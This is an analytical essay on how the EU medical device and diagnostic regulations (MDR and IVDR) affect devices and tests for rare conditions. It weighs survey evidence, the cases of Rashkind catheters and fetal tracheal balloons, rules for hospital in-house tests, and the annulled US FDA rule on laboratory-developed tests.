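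The Commission-funded survey gives even less information about the number of devices withdrawn. The Austrian National Public Health Institute asked manufacturers how many devices they had on the market, under review and certified, but only whether they had withdrawn any. A firm that had dropped one outdated bandage would have given the same answer as a firm that had dropped nine tenths of its implants.

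Such a question also picks up normal turnover. Suppose that a manufacturer has 20 products and that each has a 3% chance of retirement in any year, with no change in the law. The chance that at least one disappears within five years is

1 − 0.97^(20 × 5) ≈ 95%

A firm with a single product has about a 14% chance of withdrawing it. Large companies should therefore report more withdrawals than small ones even if the regulations affect both equally, which may explain part of the gap in EY's results. The 3% is only an illustration, since none of the surveys measured how often firms retired products before the MDR. Without that baseline, the finding that 48% of device manufacturers had withdrawn something is weak evidence of the regulation's effect. The reasons manufacturers gave are more informative, although they are self-reported.

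The EU lacks a good count of the products on sale before the MDR, which makes it hard to measure how many have left the market since. According to the European Commission's evaluation, no comprehensive central database covered the devices on sale under the directives. The existing databank had a limited scope and was closed to the public, and several member states built their own, partly incompatible registers. The replacement, a European database called EUDAMED, was delayed.

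Devices are hard to count even with a database. The 152 manufacturers in the latest survey had 134,018 devices on sale under the old directives, but this figure counts catalogue entries, and a screw sold in 30 lengths can fill 30 of them. If a manufacturer dropped 29 of those lengths, the loss would look large, although surgeons might miss only the shortest screw, which is used in children. Nobody has produced a count weighted by patients that also records which of them had an adequate alternative, though it would be far more useful.

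The results also depend on which firms answered. The Austrian National Public Health Institute could not calculate a response rate, because trade associations, authorities and others passed on the survey link and nobody knows how many firms received it. It estimated that the device manufacturers who replied accounted for about 4% of all applications and certificates under the MDR. Test makers were better represented, with 38% of applications and 16% of certificates under the IVDR. The number of participating device manufacturers also fell from 501 in the first round to 152 in the third.

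Firms with a grievance have more reason to complete a long questionnaire, which would exaggerate the losses. The sponsors may also have an interest, since the four German bodies wrote that they wanted evidence to support a revision of the regulations. Other distortions understate the losses, because companies that have closed cannot answer and firms that have not begun moving to the MDR may be missed. Of the device manufacturers in MedTech Europe's 2024 survey, 93% had already moved at least part of their range to the MDR, and the association warned that the results did not represent firms that had not begun.

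It is also too early for a final count. In October 2025, 38% of device manufacturers had certificates for at most a tenth of the products they meant to keep, while 35% had them for more than nine tenths. Manufacturers in the first group could still drop products when the notified body sends a quotation or asks for another study. Those that obtain certificates must decide again at renewal, and only 22 of the 87 firms with MDR certificates had renewed one. A reform that lowers the cost of certification soon enough could save some of the remaining products.

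### Why manufacturers report few orphan losses and doctors report many

The German survey's 64% is much higher than the share in the Commission-funded survey mostly because its denominator is smaller. The German bodies counted only the 22 firms that had ever sold an orphan device, 14 of which had dropped one. Those 14 are 5.7% of all 245 manufacturers. In the Commission-funded survey, run by the Austrian institute, nine of 161 device manufacturers (5.6%) reported such losses in the round to October 2024, and five of 152 (3.3%) did in the latest round.

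Few firms report losing orphan devices, largely because few firms make them. Among those that do, losses seem to be common. The German figure is imprecise, since even a random sample of 22 would leave a range of roughly 40% to 80%. But MedTech Europe's survey had a similar result, with just under half of the makers of orphan devices planning to drop at least some of them. Both results come from bodies that want lighter rules. The Austrian institute could check them by asking its respondents whether they have ever sold an orphan device, which it does not do now.

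The institute's questions mentioned "orphan/niche devices", but the note beneath them gave only the EU's definition of an orphan device. That definition covers devices specifically intended for a condition that affects no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU, where alternatives are insufficient or the device promises a benefit over them. This excludes much of what doctors have in mind, such as the smallest size of an ordinary breathing tube, even if only premature babies need it, or an adult catheter that heart surgeons use in children without official approval. The catheter's manufacturer may not know about this use. The definition dates from 2024, so firms had to apply it retrospectively to products they withdrew in 2021 or 2022.

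The term "orphan" suits diagnostic tests even less well. The four German bodies note that the EU's guidance on orphan devices does not cover tests at all. A test for a disease with 500 new patients a year may be used on 20,000 people who turn out not to have it, so its maker could reasonably be unsure whether to call it an orphan. The zero among 30 test makers is therefore less reassuring than it looks. In MedTech Europe's survey, 26.6% of test makers said they would move less than 5% of their orphan products to the IVDR, though it is unclear whether that includes firms with hardly any such products. Hospital laboratories also make many of their own tests for rare diseases, which surveys of manufacturers do not cover.

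Doctors and manufacturers also count different events, since one company may supply a device to specialist hospitals across the continent. If ten firms each withdraw one device, each used by a hundred hospitals, a survey of manufacturers can record at most ten losses, while a survey of doctors could receive a thousand reports. A firm that drops twenty orphan devices still counts as one firm.

The doctors who replied were not typical either. The European Society of Cardiology supplied 41% of the answers to the BioMed Alliance's survey, and almost half of those who replied used the affected device for children or for patients with rare diseases. A specialist who can no longer get a catheter is more likely to answer a survey about missing devices than a general surgeon who hasn't noticed any missing. The doctors' replies are poor evidence of how common withdrawals are across the whole market,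 but they can identify particular devices, while the manufacturers' surveys identify only broad categories.

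## Withdrawn devices for children's hearts and fetal surgery

In a baby born with transposition of the great arteries, the two main arteries leave the heart from the wrong sides. Blood from the lungs flows back to the lungs, and blood from the rest of the body returns to the body without picking up oxygen. Until surgeons switch the arteries, the two streams have to mix through an opening between the heart's upper chambers. *Transcatheter Interventions for Neonates with Congenital Heart Disease* describes how the baby becomes severely short of oxygen if that opening is too small.

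The Rashkind procedure, introduced in 1966, enlarges the opening. A doctor threads a catheter into the heart through a vein in the groin or the umbilical cord, inflates a small balloon on the far side of the opening and pulls it back sharply, which tears the wall. Doctors can do this at the baby's bedside, using ultrasound to guide the balloon. According to *Impact of Bedside Balloon Atrial Septostomy in Neonates*, doing it there is faster than in an X-ray laboratory and less likely to injure the heart valves.

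Few babies need the procedure. Melvin and colleagues (2022) report that transposition affects fewer than 1 in 3,000 babies, and that tricuspid atresia, another defect that can require the balloon, affects fewer than 1 in 9,000. The EU has about 3.6 million births a year, so at most 1,600 babies a year have either defect, and some of them will not need the procedure.

### The Rashkind catheters

Three companies supplied these catheters in Europe at the start of 2019. That March, Edwards Lifesciences recalled its two models, the Miller and the Fogarty, because some balloons were hard to deflate, broke up or came off. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced the fault to the design of the production process. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Miller Balloon Atrioseptostomy Catheter* (2019) lists 1,564 affected Miller catheters worldwide. MedTech Dive reported no deaths, but one infant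 had needed an invasive procedure to retrieve a detached balloon.

Edwards Lifesciences had no date for a replacement. Its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2019) directed hospitals to the other two suppliers, Medtronic and a small American company called NuMED. In August 2020, after two injuries and one death, Medtronic recalled its catheter too because it could break or fail during use.

The MDR did not apply until May 2021, so it did not cause these recalls, but it may have contributed to what followed. Medtronic had also stopped making its catheter, and the FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Rashkind Balloon Septostomy Catheters for Quality Issues* attributes this only to "reasons unrelated to this recall". One possible reason is low sales, since the recall covered 142 units in the United States, distributed over 27 months. Another is the approaching cost of an EU certificate.

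Edwards obtained a new US clearance for both its catheter models in August 2022, according to Innolitics, but Marc Gewillig, a paediatric cardiologist in Leuven, still counted them as withdrawn from Europe in late 2023. The clearance does not prove that Edwards resumed sales anywhere. If Edwards did, the fault would explain why the catheters left Europe, and the MDR might explain why they did not return, because a significantly altered device could not rely on its old certificate.

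That left NuMED, which sold a catheter called the Z-5 and had developed a successor, the Z-6. The company gave Melvin and colleagues its assessment costs for the two:

| | EU | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment fee | €135,844 every five years | €3,030, once | €7,412, then €283 a year |
| Time for review | 18–24 months | 30 days | 47 days |

The difference is real, but the figures are not quite comparable, because the American ones are for a shortened review of changes to a firm's existing device and the fee is a small-business rate. RegDataLab's *510(k) K211910* confirms the speed, showing that the FDA received the Z-6 application on 21 June 2021 and cleared it on 19 July.

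The European fee also looks more affordable when spread over sales. If NuMED sold 500 catheters a year in the EU, the fee would add about 54 euros to the cost of each. Even if staff time and other work quadrupled the total, it would be about 217 euros a catheter, which is little compared with the cost of emergency heart surgery. The waiting time was a more immediate threat, because NuMED's old certificate was due to expire in July 2023, and Melvin and colleagues expected the company to lose access to the EU market for at least a year.

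Doctors gave different accounts of what happened next. In June 2023, the paediatric associations that warned of avoidable deaths wrote in *Urgent action needed to secure continued access to essential medical devices* that Rashkind balloons "have become unavailable". A month later, doctors in Munich described the Z-6 as the only balloon they could get. Gewillig, in *Disappearing Orphan Devices*, listed the Z-6 as never introduced in Europe because of the MDR's cost, but noted that hospitals were using an FDA-approved balloon under derogations, temporary national permissions to use a device without an EU certificate. Each derogation covered one country for six months. If that balloon was the Z-6, all three accounts could be roughly true, depending on the country and the month.

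By 2025 French hospitals were receiving the Z-6. *Cathéters d’atrioseptostomie Z-6* (2025), a notice from the French regulator ANSM, records a shortage that began that July and that ANSM expected to end by December. In the meantime, the distributor, pfm medical (2025), offered hospitals the older Z-5. ANSM does not say whether either catheter had an MDR certificate. The EU extended its deadlines in March 2023, four months before NuMED's certificate was due to expire, and this may have kept the Z-5 on the market.

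### What doctors used instead

Most of the known consequences involve switching catheters. Unlike the balloons some doctors were used to, the NuMED catheter goes in over a guide wire, which is awkward under ultrasound. Melvin and colleagues reported that some doctors therefore preferred to move babies to the catheter laboratory, giving up the advantages of bedside treatment.

*Balloon-Atrioseptostomy in Small Children Using an Embolectomy Catheter* (Dalla Pozza, Hermann and Haas, 2023) explains that the Z-6's tip may not bend enough for the heart of a baby under 2 kg, and that the tube used to insert it may injure the vein. For a premature baby of 1.2 kg, the Munich team instead used an Edwards catheter designed to pull clots out of arteries. They shaped its tip by hand and drew the balloon through the opening three times, the last time filled with 1.5 ml of fluid, twice the manufacturer's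 limit. The baby's oxygen saturation rose from 65% to 85%.

Dalla Pozza and colleagues thought the clot catheter was promising for other small babies, so the substitute may suit some patients better than the approved product. But they reported on only one patient and warned that a burst balloon could make the catheter impossible to remove. A hospital where the same improvisation went badly might be less likely to publish the result.

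If no balloon were available, the alternatives would be much worse. Melvin and colleagues listed stretching the opening with a stationary balloon, emergency surgery to switch the arteries, and an artificial lung followed by surgery. Gewillig added that babies could suffer brain damage from lack of oxygen or be operated on at night by a second-choice team. These are experienced doctors' expectations, and they are credible because the procedure is so well established. No published study appears to have counted babies who went without a balloon or compared outcomes before and after the withdrawals. The only documented harms in this case are the injuries and the death that prompted the two recalls.

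### Balloons for the windpipe of a fetus

In congenital diaphragmatic hernia, abdominal organs move through a hole in the diaphragm into the chest of the fetus and leave the lungs too little room to grow. In moderate or severe cases, surgeons can block the windpipe for several weeks, a treatment called fetoscopic endoluminal tracheal occlusion (FETO). They pass a thin endoscope into the uterus and through the mouth of the fetus, then inflate a balloon below its vocal cords. The balloon traps the fluid that the lungs produce, which gradually expands them. *Fetoscopic Endoluminal Tracheal Occlusion-Synergic Therapies in the Prenatal Treatment* gives the usual time for placing the balloon as 27 to 29 weeks of pregnancy in severe cases and 30 to 32 weeks in moderate ones. Doctors usually remove it at about 34 weeks, since a baby born with the balloon in place cannot breathe.

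In two randomised trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, Deprest and colleagues compared FETO with waiting until birth to treat the baby.

| Severity of the hernia | Survived to leave hospital, FETO | Survived to leave hospital, no FETO |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 16 of 40 (40%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Moderate | 62 of 98 (63%) | 49 of 98 (50%) |

In severe cases, one more baby survived for every four treated. The difference in moderate cases was smaller and could have been due to chance. Early labour is a serious risk of the procedure. In the trial of severe cases, 75% of the babies in the FETO group were born prematurely, compared with 29% of the others.

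Balt, a French company, made the Goldbal balloon that surgeons used and the Baltacci catheter that delivers it. Balt had designed them to block abnormal blood vessels in the brain and elsewhere, so using them in a fetus was off-label, meaning outside the purpose the manufacturer claims. According to ANSM's *Goldballoon, Baltacci pour largage de ballonnet* (2022), the balloon's certificate would expire on 30 November 2022, Balt did not plan to certify either product under the MDR, and the company had set aside a safety stock. *Lifesaving Treatments for the Tiniest Patients* reports that European centres rushed to buy as many balloons as they could.

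Sterile latex balloons expire, so fetal surgery centres cannot stockpile them for long. Russo, Benachi and colleagues (2025), in *The Fall Out of the 2017 European Medical Device Regulation*, surveyed 50 centres worldwide, and 37 of the 39 that used the balloon replied. By then, every balloon in Europe had expired. Centres in Australasia and South America had supply problems too, and some centres were importing balloons from other countries. Balt agreed to supply European centres that obtained a derogation from their national authority, but Russo and colleagues could offer no standard procedure for getting one.

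FETO continued in Europe. About two thirds of the patients who had the procedure at the university hospital in Leuven in 2025 came from abroad, according to UZ Leuven's *Smart balloon avoids the need for a second surgical procedure* (2026). The hospital was also testing a new balloon with a magnetic valve. The pregnant woman walks around an MRI scanner, whose magnetic field opens the valve and deflates the balloon, so she doesn't need a second operation. The balloon deflated in every case in the study, and the results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. *Fetoscopic endoluminal tracheal occlusion with Smart-TO balloon* (Sananès, Basurto and colleagues, 2023) had set out the plan for evaluating it.

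The new balloon may turn out better than the one Balt withdrew, but its developers were already working on it before the withdrawal. Russo and colleagues did not expect any alternative to reach the market before 2026, more than three years after Balt's certificate expired. In those years European families depended on old stock, derogations and research studies.

The case for blaming the regulation is stronger here than for the Rashkind catheters. Russo and colleagues, who had been in direct contact with Balt, attributed the withdrawal to the need to recertify devices that doctors had long considered safe. No recall preceded it, and Balt continued to sell the products elsewhere. BiotechHunter's *Fetal Endoscopic Tracheal Occlusion (FETO) Trial for Congenital Diaphragmatic Hernia (CDH)* lists a New York trial that was due to start using the same balloon and catheter in September 2025.

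The balloon was withdrawn despite evidence from randomised trials that it saves lives, which few devices for rare conditions have. The trials tested it in fetal surgery, a use that Balt did not claim. To benefit from them, Balt would have had to add fetal surgery to the balloon's stated purpose and take on the liability that this brings, for very few sales.

The trials make it possible to estimate the harm if the balloon became completely unavailable. If 20 fetuses with severe hernias went without FETO, about five more babies would be expected to die. Because the trial was small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to nine. The number of fetuses who actually went without treatment is unknown, and it could be zero if derogations and studies covered everyone. The harm is therefore still a risk that doctors feared, although it is much better quantified than in the Rashkind case.

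### Lists of missing devices

The range of products that heart specialists worry about is much wider. Gewillig's slides contain 40 entries, some of which cover several products.

| Status in late 2023, according to Gewillig | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn before October 2022 | 12 | Edwards and Medtronic Rashkind balloons, Cook's Formula stents, catheters with small curves for children, a 3M heating cushion |
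| Withdrawn later, or due to be | 15 | Long sheaths for delivering stents, stiff guide wires, a balloon kit for the mitral valve, temporary pacing wires |
| Probably to be withdrawn, depending on notified body costs | 7 | Stents, balloons and a snare, all made by AndraTec |
| Never introduced in the EU because of cost | 3 | NuMED's Z-6, a stent for a narrowed aorta, a surgical robot for use inside the heart |
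| Development stopped | 2 | Osypka's and Bentley's breakable stents |
| Temporarily interrupted | 1 | A guide wire for use in MRI scanners |

Only about two thirds of these entries are withdrawals, and some of those had probably not yet taken effect. The Z-6 is the clearest example of a device on the list that became available after all, as it later reached French hospitals. A German count from early 2022 is less precise because it gives only a combined total for products lost and products at risk. Vrana and Dehn (2022), in *Medical Device Regulation and its impact on children with congenital heart disease*, cited German paediatric cardiologists who put that total at more than 100.

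Gewillig attributed the withdrawals to the change from the old directives to the MDR, but his list does not support that for every item. It includes the two Rashkind brands that their makers had recalled for faults, and an older surgical robot that its manufacturer might have retired anyway. Gewillig disclosed financial relationships with several manufacturers, including NuMED, Medtronic and Edwards. These relationships are a reason to check individual entries, though they are common among specialists who help to develop devices and do not make the list wrong.

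Cook withdrew its Formula 414 stent from the European market in 2021. The stent was sold for kidney arteries, but doctors also used it in newborns to hold open a narrowed aorta or the outlet from the heart to the lungs, because it fitted over a thin guide wire. Cook's other sizes need thicker wires and may suit newborns less well. The remaining options include surgery and stretching the vessel with a balloon. Melvin and colleagues described the withdrawal as a change in Cook's product range and gave neither a safety defect nor a specific cost as the reason. They did not measure what happened to the babies.

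Such off-label uses are normal in paediatric cardiology. Gewillig estimated that 63% of patients are treated with at least one device off-label, and that 99% of stent implantations are off-label. A company deciding whether to keep selling a kidney stent looks at sales for kidneys, and doctors get little chance to tell it that newborns need the stent too. Melvin and colleagues noted in 2024 that doctors tend to learn of a withdrawal long after the company has decided on it. They also acknowledged that the specialists' surveys behind such lists "were not systematic".

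Gewillig's slides include an example of how much a manufacturer may have to spend on a device with a good record. Autotissue's Matrix patch, made from the tissue around a horse's heart, has had a CE mark since 2012. By May 2023 surgeons had implanted more than 16,000 worldwide, with no safety corrections. That record is reassuring, but it depends on hospitals noticing and reporting problems. For the new assessment the company uploaded 230 documents, totaling 2,634 pages, at a cost of more than 811,000 euros, six times NuMED's quoted fee. Spread over five years of average past sales, that cost is about 110 euros a patch, so the company could probably recover it.

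### Whether manufacturers used the MDR as an excuse

Some representatives of heart patients doubted the manufacturers' explanation. At a meeting at the European Medicines Agency in March 2022, Vrana and Dehn, who represented the European Heart Network and the German Heart Foundation, asked why so many products had already disappeared when manufacturers still had, by their estimate, three years to recertify them. They suggested that companies might be using the MDR as an excuse to drop products that were "not highly profitable".

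The general deadline was then May 2024, a little over two years away, but there were ordinary reasons to stop production earlier. An old certificate could expire well before the deadline. Balt's had less than nine months left when Vrana and Dehn spoke, and NuMED's had about 16. Reviews took 18 months or more, so both companies would have had to apply before the meeting to avoid a gap. A company that saw no prospect of recovering the cost of a new certificate also had no reason to wait for the deadline before stopping production.

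Sales outside Europe are more informative. Balt kept supplying the Goldbal elsewhere, so the balloon was evidently still worth making, and something specific to Europe had changed the company's decision. Medtronic stopped making its Rashkind catheter altogether, nine months before the MDR applied. The prospect of new costs in Europe may have contributed, but a company that gives up a product worldwide probably has other reasons too. There is too little public information to decide about Cook's stent.

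In many cases both explanations will be partly true, because the products most exposed to a new fixed cost are also the ones a company would most like to drop. The question for policy is whether the company would have kept the product if certification had been cheaper. The company's own statement is weak evidence, because blaming a law hurts its reputation less than admitting that sick newborns were not a profitable market. *Orphan medical devices* acknowledges that the commercial reasons for some withdrawals never become public.

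## Tests for rare diseases made by companies and hospital laboratories

Many hospitals make their own diagnostic tests, though few could make a balloon catheter for a newborn's heart. For many rare diseases, these are the only tests that exist. A laboratory may build one from basic chemicals and a published method, or adapt a company's kit to a type of sample that the company never approved. If the hospital makes the test and uses it only on its own premises, EU law treats it as an in-house device. Americans call it a laboratory-developed test.

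### How many tests hospitals make themselves

The most detailed count comes from the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium. In *The new IVD Regulation 2017/746*, Vermeersch, Van Aelst and Dequeker (2020) classified 922 laboratory tests there. They found that 41.8% were CE-marked commercial tests used as the manufacturer intended and 47.1% were in-house tests. Most of the rest were commercial tests that the laboratory had modified or used for another purpose.

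But the CE-marked tests produced 97.6% of the hospital's 11.5 million results a year. That is about 29,000 results for each CE-marked test and about 500 for each of the others, many of which the hospital made itself.

For 377 of the in-house tests, the Leuven study also recorded the main reason for using them. In 71.9% of cases, no commercial test existed. In 14.3%, the laboratory used its own method because of its analytical requirements, and in 11.9%, it was already using its own test when a commercial one appeared.

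Other laboratories report very different shares of in-house tests, depending mainly on how specialised they are. *Critical implications of IVDR for innovation in diagnostics* (Dombrink, Lubbers and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 survey in which 150 laboratories, mostly in public or university hospitals, gave figures for about 30,000 tests. On average, 26% were in-house, and genetics was among the fields with the highest share. The survey did not aim to be representative. *The new EU regulation on in vitro diagnostic medical devices* (Lubbers, Schilhabel and colleagues, 2021) cites a Dutch inventory in which about one laboratory in four made at least half its tests, and a questionnaire in which specialised blood laboratories made 80% of theirs.

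Companies leave these tests to hospitals partly because sales are low. Dombrink and colleagues add that some tests are too complex or hard to automate, or need patient samples as controls, which a company may struggle to obtain. A hospital that treats these patients already has the samples and doesn't need to sell the test.

### What Article 5(5) requires

The 1998 directive left in-house tests to national law. Article 5(5) of the IVDR set the first EU-wide conditions for them. A hospital that meets these conditions needs neither a CE marking nor a notified body. *Regulation of laboratory-developed tests and in-house in vitro diagnostic medical devices* (Kahles, Volckmar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the conditions, which the EU is phasing in.

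| Point | What the hospital must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | Meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in the regulation's Annex I | May 2022 |
| (a) | Not transfer the test to another legal entity | May 2022 |
| (b) | Make and use the test under a suitable quality management system | May 2024 |
| (c) | Run a laboratory that complies with ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules | May 2024 |
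| (d) | Justify why no equivalent test on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance | End of 2030 |
| (e) | Explain to the national authority, on request, why it makes, modifies and uses the test | May 2024 |
| (f) | Publish a declaration that identifies the test and justifies any safety requirement it does not fully meet | May 2024 |
| (g), (h) | For class D tests, document the design, manufacture and performance, and follow that documentation | May 2024 |
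| (i) | Review experience with the test and correct any problems | May 2024 |

The exemption does not cover tests made on an industrial scale. Member states may inspect hospitals, restrict particular types of in-house test and apply the documentation rules in (g) and (h) to lower risk classes, as Germany has done.

Annex I contains almost 200 requirements, though not all are relevant to every test. Dombrink and colleagues point out that a laboratory that complies with ISO 15189 already has much of the necessary documentation. But in *Urgent call to the European Commission to simplify and contextualize IVDR* (2025), a paper for the European federation of laboratory medicine, Cobbaert, Schweiger and colleagues complain that accreditation bodies and national authorities inspect the same laboratories and may reach conflicting conclusions.

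Under point (a), a laboratory may share its written method with another hospital but not the prepared reagents. The second hospital must either make the test itself and meet all the conditions, or send its patients' samples away, which Cobbaert and colleagues warn can cause delays and damage samples. The IVDR kept this restriction from the older directive.

### The equivalence clause

Point (d) can prohibit an accurate test that a hospital wants to keep, because the hospital loses the exemption for its own version if a company sells an equivalent test that meets the patients' needs. Cobbaert and colleagues describe how this could discourage invention. If a laboratory develops a test and publishes the method, and a manufacturer then brings out a commercial version, the laboratory must show that its own test is better or buy the manufacturer's.

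The hospital makes the comparison itself, and the national authority can check it. But the regulation does not define "equivalent", and the EU's 2023 guidance on the exemption is not binding. In January 2026, *Despite good intentions, the regulation on in vitro diagnostic medical devices (IVDR)* still raised the question of whether a laboratory could keep its own test because it ran on equipment the laboratory already had, when an equally good commercial test needed a dedicated machine. Price is also a doubtful justification, because the clause mentions patients' needs and performance but not cost.

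Kahles and colleagues call the clause an "industry privilege", but there is a reasonable case for it. Companies, unlike hospitals, have to pay for certification, so a company may never sell enough tests to break even if hospitals can keep using their own versions indefinitely. A certified test used by many hospitals could also give more consistent results than if each hospital made its own. However, Dombrink and colleagues warn that a single commercial test could become an expensive monopoly and miss very rare abnormalities that a specialist laboratory would have looked for.

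The EU has postponed the clause from 2028 to the end of 2030, and the Commission's pending reform would delete it.

### A test used 40 times a year

Suppose a hospital laboratory runs a genetic test for a rare inherited disorder 40 times a year and finds the disorder in four patients. No commercial test exists. Preparing the required documents takes 80 hours of a specialist's time, and keeping them up to date takes 40 hours a year, at 60 euros an hour. (These figures are invented.) Over five years the paperwork costs 16,800 euros, or 84 euros per test. If the laboratory ran the test 4,000 times a year, the same paperwork would cost 84 cents per test.

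A hospital could probably afford 84 euros for a diagnosis that may determine a child's treatment, but finding the staff time for the documentation is harder. A laboratory with 100 such tests needs 8,000 hours at the start and then 4,000 hours a year, which is more than two full-time posts. Some documents can cover several tests, so the hours needed may be lower. But the people who understand these tests well enough to document them usually also run them and interpret the results. A laboratory director might drop the least used tests to free up these people's time, without considering sales or profit.

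The evidence is also limited, because the laboratory sees only 20 patients with the disorder in five years. If its test detects all 20, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, so the test might miss one patient in seven. ESHG and EURORDIS's *Rare diseases diagnostics (i.e. “orphan diagnostics”) should be exempt* (2023), a letter to the Commission from European geneticists and patient groups, argues that the IVDR calls for large groups of patients that do not exist for most rare diseases. Point (f) helps because it lets a hospital explain why it has not fully met a requirement, but it is less clear how much explanation will satisfy an inspector.

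Suppose the equivalence clause takes effect unchanged and a company starts selling a certified test in 2031. If that test detects the same mutations equally well, the hospital must stop using its own, even if the commercial one costs 250 euros more per patient. That adds 10,000 euros a year to the laboratory's costs, but patients still get their diagnosis. If the commercial test misses a mutation that is common among local families, the hospital can keep its own test if it can document the difference. With four positive samples a year, a convincing comparison could take a long time unless the laboratory has stored old samples or can borrow some.

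The most serious loss could come later, if the company withdraws its test. Suppose the clause makes 30 hospitals replace their in-house tests with the commercial one, and each uses it 40 times a year. The company would sell 1,200 tests a year, fewer than the 1,485 it would need to cover the median certification costs at a margin of 20 euros a test. If it therefore withdrew the test when the certificate came up for renewal, the hospitals could lawfully make their own again. But by then they might have lost the trained staff and the control samples, and they would have to validate the method from the beginning.

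### What laboratories have stopped doing

There is little evidence of actual losses so far. The best is from *The Impacts of the European Union In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation Survey* (2024), which the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, carried out in March and April 2023. Only 45 people responded, 32 of them from the EU or the United Kingdom, which the society counted together.

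| Effect reported by the 32 EU and UK respondents | Number |
|---|---|
| The laboratory offers fewer molecular tests than before the IVDR | 3 |
| It offers more | 6 |
| No change | 18 |
| Unsure | 5 |

Twice as many laboratories had expanded their range as had reduced it, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be chance. There was more evidence of a shift towards commercial products. Of the 29 EU and UK respondents who answered a question about commercial kits, 11 used more of them than before and one used fewer. One laboratory had stopped supplying its own reagents to other laboratories because of the IVDR.

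The report's conclusion also mentions a respondent that had removed 75% of the devices it offered. The respondent was outside the EU and was describing products it had supplied to Europe, so the figure doesn't measure how many tests European hospitals have given up.

The survey took place a year before most of the conditions in Article 5(5) applied. The equivalence clause still does not apply, so any laboratory that has dropped an in-house test because of it did so in anticipation. Leuven's more recent figures are also inconclusive. According to the BioMed Alliance's *essential role of in-house devices in the IVD Sector*, in-house tests made up 25% of the hospital's 2,200 tests in 2026, down from 47% in 2020. That is 550 in-house tests, more than the 434 or so in the earlier study. The hospital was probably counting a wider range of tests, in which case neither the fall in share nor the rise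 in number shows a trend.

When commercial tests disappear, hospitals may need to make more of their own. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's 2024 survey of hospitals and health professionals, 13% of respondents reported recent trouble obtaining commercial tests in connection with the IVDR, and 15% expected trouble in the next year or two. Respondents named 13 products, including culture media for bacteria and tests for syphilis and gonorrhoea, but none was identifiably a test for a rare disease.

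The predictions are much gloomier. Dombrink and colleagues expected laboratories to run fewer in-house tests because of the work of justifying them. Cobbaert and colleagues wrote that laboratories might try to get rid of theirs, leaving patients with metabolic and other rare diseases worse off. The geneticists and patient groups foresaw missed, late and inaccurate diagnoses. Switzerland has adopted similar rules, and *IVDR*, an analysis of microbiology laboratories, predicted that small laboratories there would not survive the added costs.

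The people making these forecasts run such laboratories or depend on them, so they know well which tests are hard to maintain, but nearly all were arguing for lighter rules. In the 2023 survey, more than 60% of respondents still intended to develop new in-house tests, and fewer than 10% intended to stop.

### The case for stricter control

A test can correctly measure a substance or detect a mutation (analytical validity) without correctly indicating whether the patient has the disease or will respond to a drug (clinical validity). In the United States, inspections under CLIA, the federal law on medical laboratories, cover analytical but not clinical validity, although New York State and some accreditation bodies also require evidence of clinical validity. Inspectors come every two years, so a laboratory can start using a new test on patients before anyone outside the laboratory has examined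 it.

The FDA had long argued that it could regulate these tests as medical devices, but had generally chosen not to. In 2015, it published 20 case studies as evidence that this was unsafe. One concerned OvaSure, a blood test for ovarian cancer whose false positives could have led healthy women to have their ovaries removed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA examined the first 125 applications from laboratories for their own molecular tests for the virus and found problems with the design or validation of 82.

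In *Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance* (2022), Pfeifer and colleagues asked laboratories to look for mutations that determine whether a bowel cancer drug is suitable. Of the 19 that completed both parts of the exercise, seven reported every mutation correctly and nine made at least five errors. Most errors involved simulated data files, which test a laboratory's software but not its handling of real tissue.

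This is good evidence that some laboratories validate their tests badly, but weaker evidence of how many patients were harmed, because the COVID-19 figures describe applications and the cancer study used artificial samples. None of it is mainly about rare diseases. The harm from a bad test also depends heavily on how many healthy people take it. A screening test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people produces about 1,000 false alarms if 100,000 people take it. In the example of 40 tests a year, where 36 patients do not have the disorder, the same error rate produces about one false alarm every three years.

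Rare tests can still be unsafe. A laboratory with four positive results a year may take a decade to notice a fault that a busy one would find in a month. A wrong genetic result can also affect a patient's relatives and their decisions about having children. Cobbaert and Neumaier (2025), in *Safeguarding innovation in precision laboratory diagnostics*, reject the idea that in-house tests are "garage-developed" and note that they go through the same quality assurance schemes as commercial tests. This is a fair reply for accredited laboratories, but Cobbaert and colleagues acknowledge that accreditation practice varies across Europe. They want the EU to make accreditation compulsory for laboratories that use in-house tests.

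### The American rule and its annulment

In May 2024 the FDA adopted a rule that would have brought laboratory-developed tests under its device requirements in stages, starting in May 2025. Laboratories would have had to report faulty tests, register with the agency and, for many new tests, obtain clearance or approval before use. The FDA estimated that the rule would cost about 1.3 billion dollars a year, with a range of roughly 0.6 to 3.6 billion. It estimated the benefits, mostly from avoided harm, at about 3.5 billion dollars a year, with a range of 1 to 11 billion. The lowest estimate of the benefits was therefore below the central estimate of the cost.

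The rule would have affected nearly 1,200 laboratories, so the average cost per laboratory would have been about 1.1 million dollars a year. Large commercial laboratories would have paid much more and small ones less, but a small laboratory has fewer patients over whom to spread the cost of a review. The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade body, told Congress that laboratories would have to drop tests because FDA approval was so expensive. AdvaMedDx, which represents manufacturers of commercial tests, supported the rule. Its members already had to satisfy the FDA, so they stood to gain if their competitors had to as well.

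The FDA had tried to limit the losses. Tests already in use would not have needed its approval, whereas the EU gave commercial tests no such exemption when it introduced the IVDR. A hospital laboratory could also have introduced a new test without approval, but only for patients with an unmet need who were treated within the same health system. This would have helped a large university hospital more than a small clinic that sends its samples elsewhere. For many rare diseases, only a few laboratories in the country offer a test, and most of their samples come from outside their own health system.

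None of this took effect, because the laboratory association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued, and a federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule on 31 March 2025. The court held that these tests are mainly professional services, not devices, and that Congress had already given laboratories their own system of supervision under CLIA. It ruled on the FDA's legal powers and did not find that the tests were accurate enough. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

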